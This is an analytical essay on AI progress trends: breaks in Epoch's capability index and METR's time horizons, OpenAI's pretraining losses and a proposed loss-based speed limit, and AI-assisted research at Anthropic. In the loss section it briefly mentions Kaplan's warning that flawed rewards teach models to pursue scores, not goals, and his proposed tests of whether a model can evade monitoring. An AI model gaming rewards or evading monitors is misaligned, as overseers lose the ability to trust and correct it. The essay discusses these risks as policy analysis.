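| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The first round of Epoch AI's out-of-sample test used ECI data up to June 2024, METR data up to January 2024, mathematics results up to September 2024 and WeirdML results up to January 2025. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error over the following six months.

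With so few models, a single one could change which curve ranked first. Epoch AI therefore repeated the ranking, leaving out one observation each time, or a tenth of the days when the data was daily. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the one ranked first overall in at least 5% of repetitions.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On each of these measures, though, several accelerating curves performed almost as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best, with no sign of acceleration.

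WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers have not trained their models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training.

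None of the eight trends compared has a ceiling, and the five curved ones can only bend upwards, so a slowdown could have shown up only as a lower second slope in one of the broken lines. The comparison is therefore evidence for faster growth over steady growth, but it does not test an S-curve. The top-ranked trend also benefited from hindsight, because an analyst in June 2024 could not have known that reasoning models would appear three months later or that they would need a separate line.

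Six months is also too short to distinguish a broken line from a smooth acceleration. Suppose the ECI's slope had risen evenly from 6 points a year at the start of 2023 to 14 at the start of 2026. Over the next six months, a curve that kept steepening at this rate would gain 7.3 points, and a line that stayed at 14 points a year would gain 7. This 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any one model's score. After three years the difference would be 12 points, which corresponds to a time horizon about six times as long.

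The ECI scores published since then fit the broken line better than an accelerating curve. In the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, the record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. A curve that was still accelerating should have been noticeably steeper in the second period. These rates depend on three scores, and scores for Anthropic's models have risen faster since October 2025. But the record across all developers shows only one change of pace so far.

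### The break in 2024

Epoch AI has measured the change in two ways. It first split the ECI by date and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, as Epoch AI summarizes. Later it split the index by type of model and found 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. At 4.5 points per doubling, these slopes imply the following doubling times for the time horizon:

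| Split | Slower slope | Faster slope | Implied doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date, at April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 6.8 and 3.6 months |
| By type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 9 and 3.9 months |

The faster slopes agree closely, and both match METR's recent doubling times. The slower slopes differ partly because the split by type starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the split by date starts in December 2021 and so includes the large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Epoch AI warns that ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

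Progress seems to have sped up before the first reasoning models came out, which complicates the inference from the split by type that reasoning caused the change. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record among non-reasoning models had risen only to 126.5 by the end of February 2024, with Claude 3 Opus. Over the following year it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The non-reasoning slope of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The scores have wide intervals, and part of the flat stretch may only reflect when developers chose to release their models. Reasoning then added a jump of nearly 5 points, judging by the gap between the two lines in September 2024.

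An analysis posted on an online forum found similar timing in METR's data. It compared a single line through the logarithms of the horizons with two lines that meet at a breakpoint, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch AI also used to decide whether its piecewise line needed a breakpoint. For a least-squares fit this is

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln n

where n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. A breakpoint adds two parameters, its date and the second slope. With 15 models they raise the penalty by 2·ln 15, or 5.4, so the second line is worth having only if it cuts the squared errors by at least 30%. It passed this kind of test, and the analyst then removed a random fifth of the models thousands of times to see how stable the result was.

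The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May. The earliest 5% were at the start of 2023 or before. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so several non-reasoning models were already on the faster line before it. But the analyst also got a good fit by drawing separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, including those that set no record.

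The breakpoint's date is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The list of record-setters that Ge and colleagues used has no model between GPT-4's November 2023 version and GPT-4o in May 2024. A breakpoint in that gap is only the point where the two fitted lines cross, and removing models at random adds no data there. Using the same measure, Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and finds that growth became 40% faster, whereas on Epoch's own index the pace of growth nearly doubled.

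Epoch AI notes that, alongside the change in reasoning, developers began in those months to use more computation to run each model and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Some models that did not yet reason at length may also have had this training. If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth, that growth could be temporary. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than they did.

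### Whether newer tests created the break

In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (August 2026) proposes that the break came instead from a change in the tests in 2024. From that year on, developers published many new AI benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These separate models of similar ability more sharply than the older ones. Models that improve at a constant rate would then seem to improve faster when testing moves from the old benchmarks to the new.

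Lewis calculates that the ECI's benchmarks from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, so they separate models more sharply. The ratio is about two without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to keep the slopes from becoming extreme. The index fully corrects for this difference only if old and new benchmarks follow the same logistic shape. The new benchmarks also cover the skills that reasoning models are best at, so the index may have shifted towards those skills.

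METR's suite is similarly divided between single-step tasks and longer ones. A small improvement per step produces a larger improvement on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. Lewis finds that the share of METR's tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks end and the longer ones begin.

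One odd result supports this account. If an analyst changes every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on a short task into a success, the model's estimated horizon shrinks by roughly a quarter, even though its record has improved. Failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes it steeper and moves its 50% point to shorter tasks. This drop would be much less likely if short and long tasks distinguished between models equally well.

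If Lewis is right, the break in the ECI does not independently confirm the one in METR's data, because both series moved to more sensitive tests at about the same time. The mathematics index may have the same problem. Only one of its main components dates from before 2024, and that one has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes, affects the same period. The record horizon rose through roughly this range between November 2023, when GPT-4's was 3.6 minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was about 40 minutes. A modest improvement in ability could therefore have produced a large increase in the horizon during 2024.

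The flat stretch cannot explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so growth should have slowed once models passed that point. Instead, the horizon kept doubling about every four months from o3 to Opus 4.6. This objection does not apply to Lewis's explanation, because the long tasks would remain more sensitive as long as models were working through them.

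WeirdML is a single test with a low slope and shows no acceleration, but this doesn't settle the matter. Lewis's explanation predicts this result, and so does the view that reasoning models really did improve faster, if their training helps them little when they have no tools and only five attempts. A decisive test would have to let models use tools and reason at length, and keep the same questions from GPT-4 to the models of 2026 without becoming too easy. Epoch AI says the main limit on its own analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that cover such a long range of releases.

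Until such a test exists, the evidence that there was a break is stronger than the evidence for its size. The tests probably account for some of the change in slope, since they differ greatly in sensitivity and the timing of that difference fits. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because developers introduced a powerful new way of training models in the same year, and the reasoning models scored higher on the same index than other models released at the same time.

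## How well models predict text

OpenAI has one test whose questions have stayed the same from GPT-3.5 to its models of late 2026. It measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers call the average error the pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. That stage produces a base model, which developers then train further to hold conversations and reason.

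### Calculating the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". After the model reads "I really like", the probability it gives to "chocolate" is used in the average, and the same is done for every other token.

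Suppose a model gave 50% to "really", 80% to "like" and 25% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 2.2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists some of the values OpenAI published in November 2026 and the abilities it associates with them. The third column is *e* to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

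| Model | Loss | Mean probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% | Research mathematics |
| Next range OpenAI expects to matter | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

### Why OpenAI published its losses

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

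Pachocki argues for using loss partly because it stays useful for longer than benchmarks, which models soon saturate. Loss also works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI does.

Pachocki adds that unexpected abilities tend to appear as the loss falls, but concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This makes it a weaker argument for a limit at any particular value. Thezvi also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about AI models improves over time and any two measures that do so will be correlated.

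### The scaling law and its floor

The physicist Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive recounts. With a floor added, the law for computation is

L = E + a·C^(−α)

As before, C is training computation and E is the floor that no model can get below. Code has such a floor partly because a programmer may pick one of several equally good names for a variable. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and α from data. Better algorithms work like extra computation, so C can also stand for effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

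If C grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the loss falls at the rate αg(L − E). This rate shrinks as L approaches E, so the loss falls more and more slowly even though computation keeps growing at the same rate. For example, if α = 0.05, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies the avoidable loss, L − E, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. With E = 0.5, a starting loss of 0.91 and computation growing tenfold every year, the loss falls by 0.045 in the first year, 0.040 in the second and 0.035 in the third.

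Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much effective compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took, and the answer depends heavily on E. Solving the scaling law for computation gives

C₂/C₁ = ((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/α)

The values of E and α in the next table are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI's models.

| Floor E | Increase in effective compute, α = 0.05 | Increase, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37-fold | 6-fold |
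| 0.3 | 280-fold | 17-fold |
| 0.5 | 9,000-fold | 95-fold |
| 0.6 | 560,000-fold | 750-fold |

With α = 0.05, raising the loss floor from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the estimated compute for the same improvement by 32. When the floor is higher, that improvement removes a larger share of the reducible loss, which takes more compute.

OpenAI expects that when loss is near its lowest possible value, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

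### A fall seven times as fast

OpenAI's losses began to fall faster, whereas the scaling law predicts a slowing decline when computation grows steadily. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models, but left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

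The change is easy to see in the data, but the figure of seven depends heavily on the periods compared. Most of the earlier decline came in one step of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After that, the loss hardly changed for almost three years, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, it fell from about 0.91 to 0.902, or roughly 0.004 a year. The recent fall is about 40 times as fast as that. The steep line also covers less than a year of data.

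If the scaling law held with fixed constants, the new slope would require effective compute to grow about 360-fold a year with E = 0.3 and about 13,000-fold a year with E = 0.5. These figures assume α = 0.05 and a loss of 0.83, about halfway from 0.91 to 0.76. The old slope required growth of only two- to threefold a year. So either OpenAI released several years of progress in a few months, or the constants changed, or the measurement changed in some way.

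### Two years of delayed progress

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the first possibility and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, and that once it solved those problems, it could use the research and computing power it had accumulated. Gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three to four months. Gw is not certain of this explanation but thinks any alternative has to be more convincing.

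Reporting from before the break supports this account. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in 2025, describes a pause in pretraining growth. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Chips were scarce, and developers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that continuing the earlier pattern of growth would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Before the pause ended, researchers at Epoch AI expected growth to resume with GPT-6.

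The rate is much less dramatic when averaged over the pause and the catch-up. From GPT-4 to autumn 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. With α = 0.05, this would require effective compute to grow 5-fold a year if E = 0.3 and 14-fold if E = 0.5. You thought a fivefold yearly increase in computing power ambitious but perhaps feasible, and better algorithms would increase effective compute further. A backlog therefore seems the most likely main cause. This also fits OpenAI's explanation, in which automation plays a smaller part, although OpenAI adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

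Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of explanation. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's next range, in about five months at the rate since February 2026. The same drop would take about 20 months at the average rate since GPT-4 and more than three years at METR's rate for the earlier period.

### The test text and the tokenizer

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. A small test set makes each value less certain. But all the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall as large as 0.15.

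A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can distort the series more systematically. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it can often cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch.

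For example, suppose an old tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token. Its total error is 225. If a new tokenizer needs only 225 tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes instead gives the same result for both tokenizers. In the usual unit, bits per byte, it is 225/(1,000 · ln 2), or 0.32.

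The switch could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It cannot have caused the steep fall, because that began almost two years later.

If OpenAI's private test code had leaked into the training data of its newer models, it could have lowered their loss. A result from Microsoft makes that less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same text with the same tokenizer and measured a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's model had no obvious way to learn OpenAI's code, so if OpenAI's models had memorised it, they should have been well ahead.

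Microsoft's result does not rule out a change in training data. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the choices that may still improve pretraining. Training on more code would improve a model's loss on a test made of code more than it improved the model's general abilities. OpenAI recognises this problem in its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predict code much worse than their general abilities would suggest. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would show how much of the 2026 fall is specific to code.

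### Gains from reasoning

A more serious objection is that loss does not register what happens after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and by arguing that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

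| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At 4.5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that gain corresponds to a horizon about 30 times as long. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

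A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

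Since February 2026 the mismatch has run the other way. The loss has fallen much faster than before, but the ECI has shown no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers proposed explaining the mismatch by differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. In 2024 and 2025, capability could therefore rise at a constant loss as models learned to use those tokens better. If the 2026 models gained less in this way and more from better prediction, the ECI could have stayed on its trend while the loss fell faster. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.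 Testing each model with short and long output limits would show whether the benefit of extra tokens changed.

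## Computing power, better algorithms and AI assistance as sources of the growth

Loss, benchmark scores and time horizons measure the results of AI development, and how long they can keep improving depends on its inputs. In 1975, Moore addressed the same question for chips by splitting the growth in their complexity into separate factors. Growth in effective compute can be split in the same way.

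### Money, hardware and algorithms

Training computation is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, so effective compute has three factors:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If one input doubles in a year and another grows eightfold, their product grows sixteenfold. That is four doublings, one from the first input and three from the second, so the second accounts for three quarters of the growth.

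Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that better algorithms add a threefold gain each year. AI chips' performance per dollar rose 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold growth by 1.49 leaves 3.4-fold yearly growth from higher spending and other factors, such as keeping the chips busier.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share (rounded) |
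|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.4 | 1.21 | 45% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.10 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15 | 2.71 | 100% |

Cheaper hardware provides only about a seventh of the growth. At these rates effective compute doubles every 3.1 months. If hardware had not become cheaper, it would still double every 3.6 months, and if cheaper hardware were the only source of growth, it would double every 21 months. The falling price of computing, which many people mean by Moore's Law, is therefore a minor cause of recent AI progress. Training runs grew mainly because developers spent more on them.

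The three estimates cover different periods, and the figure for algorithms is the least certain.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by fixing a result, such as a certain loss, and comparing how much computation methods from different years need to reach it. If a method from 2020 needs 100 units of computation and one from 2023 needs 10, efficiency has grown tenfold. Few published models reach exactly the same loss, so researchers can also fit a scaling law to many models at once, in which the computation needed for a given loss can fall over time.

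Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This interval corresponds to efficiency growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With these limits in the table above, the share attributed to cheaper hardware stays between 12% and 18%, so the conclusion about hardware does not depend on a precise figure for algorithms.

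Later work casts doubt on treating algorithmic efficiency as a factor separate from computing power. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. The main innovations, tested on small models, accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other innovations in the literature contributed another factor of less than ten. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Once they allowed for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

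Two scaling laws with different exponents have this effect. Suppose the avoidable loss is a·C^(−α) with the old method and b·C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger than α. Setting the two equal gives the computation that the old method would need to match a new model trained with computation C. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If β/α is 1.2 (an invented figure), every tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A method that saves a factor of 4 in a small experiment would save a factor of 63 in a run a million times as large. Some of the 41% credited to algorithms in the table would therefore disappear if developers stopped increasing the size of training runs. The split is still useful for describing the past, but it does not show how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed budget.

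Better training data lowers the computation needed for a given score, just as better algorithms do, and the two effects are hard to separate by comparing published models. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones. The small models look very efficient because nobody counts the computation that went into the large ones.

### A contest with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these difficulties. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The organisers fix the target, the source of the text and the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), so contestants cannot win by buying more chips or collecting better text. They can change almost everything else about the training.

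The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of about 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, the time was under 2 minutes, and METR (2026) puts the total speed-up at 33-fold. Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer calculations, with only a minor part from running the same calculations faster. The gain is therefore mostly algorithmic progress in the sense used above.

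A 33-fold gain in 23 months is a doubling every 4.6 months, but the pace was uneven. From record 19, in January 2025, training time fell by 57% over 15 months, a 2.3-fold gain, so the earlier records must have brought a 14-fold gain in only eight months. The doubling time therefore rose from about two months to about twelve, a change that a single exponential fitted to the whole contest would not show. METR explains that early contestants mostly imported or adapted existing techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own.

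METR also estimated in July 2026 how much human work the later records took. Two prolific contestants said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model that read the code and discussion behind every record estimated 10 hours for each 1%. It had underestimated the effort on the six known records, and correcting for that raises its estimate to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, this is roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%.

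That figure is probably too low because it leaves out the research papers that inspired some records and the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. One of the two estimated that this background work took about 500 hours over a year, while METR's estimate for all work on the 82 records is only 1,650 hours. Most of the recorded time went into ideas that failed.

The work needed for a 1% gain has hardly changed since record 19, which is more surprising than the amount of work itself. At 16 hours per 1%, each halving of the training time takes about 1,100 hours. A constant number of researchers could then sustain exponential progress, whereas chip makers needed more and more of them to sustain Moore's Law. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the contest's earlier records support that doubt. Each 1% cost only about $200 before record 19, and the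 cost rose about twelvefold once the known techniques ran out.

### What AI agents added

METR (2026) counted four speedrun records credited to AI agents by April. To measure what agents can do alone, METR gave six models the code behind record 78, a training run of about 86 seconds, and a budget of up to $10,000 each for five days of work.

The measure is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. The agent is more cost-effective than people only below that budget. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

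These amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. The agents' gains were small, about as much as one or two human records bring. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would help little with other models.

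METR concludes that agents working alone had hardly sped up progress on NanoGPT. The experiment did not cover people using AI as an assistant, which is how most AI research now happens. METR says an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI assistance would be very informative but hard to organise.

### Inside Anthropic

METR got closer to that question by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores of unreleased models, staff numbers, training computation and spending on AI agents.

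METR measured the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to AP, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The interval understates how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. This is consistent with the public ECI, where the record across all developers showed no second change of slope by the summer of 2026. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

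The index may also exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress on messier work may be slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

METR rules out faster growth in training computation and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without that assistance it would still be about 1.2 times as fast.

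Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, so readers have to take this expert judgment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That motive is reasonable, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

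### How much faster researchers would have to work

Splitting growth into computation and algorithms gives a partial check on METR's result. If training computation grew no faster than before, better algorithms must have supplied all of the extra growth. Suppose ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and Anthropic resembles the average developer in the table above. Doubling the pace of progress would then raise total growth from 2.71 to 5.42 a year. Training computation would still supply 1.61, so algorithms would have to supply 3.81 instead of 1.10, about 3.5 times as much.

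Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to estimate a 2.5 to 3 times speed-up in algorithmic progress, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast through labour alone would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

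Cotra compares a tenfold effect to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's gain may not carry over to the whole company.

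Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with Claude Mythos. METR's Thomas Kwa argues from Anthropic's code output that AI has more than doubled what researchers get done, though some colleagues disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise suggests either that AI has sped up the other work as well, or that much of the additional code is worth less. A company that can easily test many more ideas will write more code even if it finds good ideas no more often than before.

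Output has changed at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic. Epoch AI examined the public code for OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated these times, and the estimates cover only software engineering, which is one part of research.

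### The case for computing power

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops a similar argument with a formula. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a developer also needs computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more of it. The formula, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt, is

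software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose software progress has tripled. If research compute stayed the same, labour would have to rise by 3^(1/0.55), or 7.4-fold. If research compute also tripled, a threefold rise in labour would be enough. Ignoring the extra compute therefore makes AI assistance look much more powerful than it is.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A rough calculation gives about the same result. When labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, measured in logarithms, and multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%.

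The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that it infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, when a company short of chips might have been unable to provide it. The two estimates also partly measure different things, because "due to AI" can be read in two ways. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra computing power nor the faster researchers, and METR's higher share is defensible. Tadepalli's lower share would be the better guide to what would happen if a regulator capped research compute and left AI assistance alone.

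The choice matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

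Monthly figures for research compute, separate from final training runs, would help most to settle the disagreement. If research compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, Tadepalli's explanation fails. If it grew in step with the use of AI, labour alone cannot account for most of the gains. A trial would be better still if it gave comparable teams the same computing budget, let only some of them use the newest model, and measured how much each team improved training efficiency. Staff numbers and spending on AI agents would help to separate human labour from AI labour. METR saw both, but the public version of its assessment omits most of the detail.

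The exponents matter too, and they may not stay fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that computing power can become the bottleneck if computing power and labour are complements, meaning each is of little use without more of the other. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same research compute still gives 3.5 times the progress. But the extra labour would give no extra progress if every idea needed an experiment of fixed size and all the chips were already busy.

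### Which inputs can keep growing

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The limits over a longer period can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Spending on a training run cannot grow 3.4-fold a year for long. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $130 billion after four years and $1.4 trillion after six. So far, revenue has kept up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors can reasonably pay for larger runs while that continues, but revenue growth must also slow before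 revenue reaches the size of the economy.

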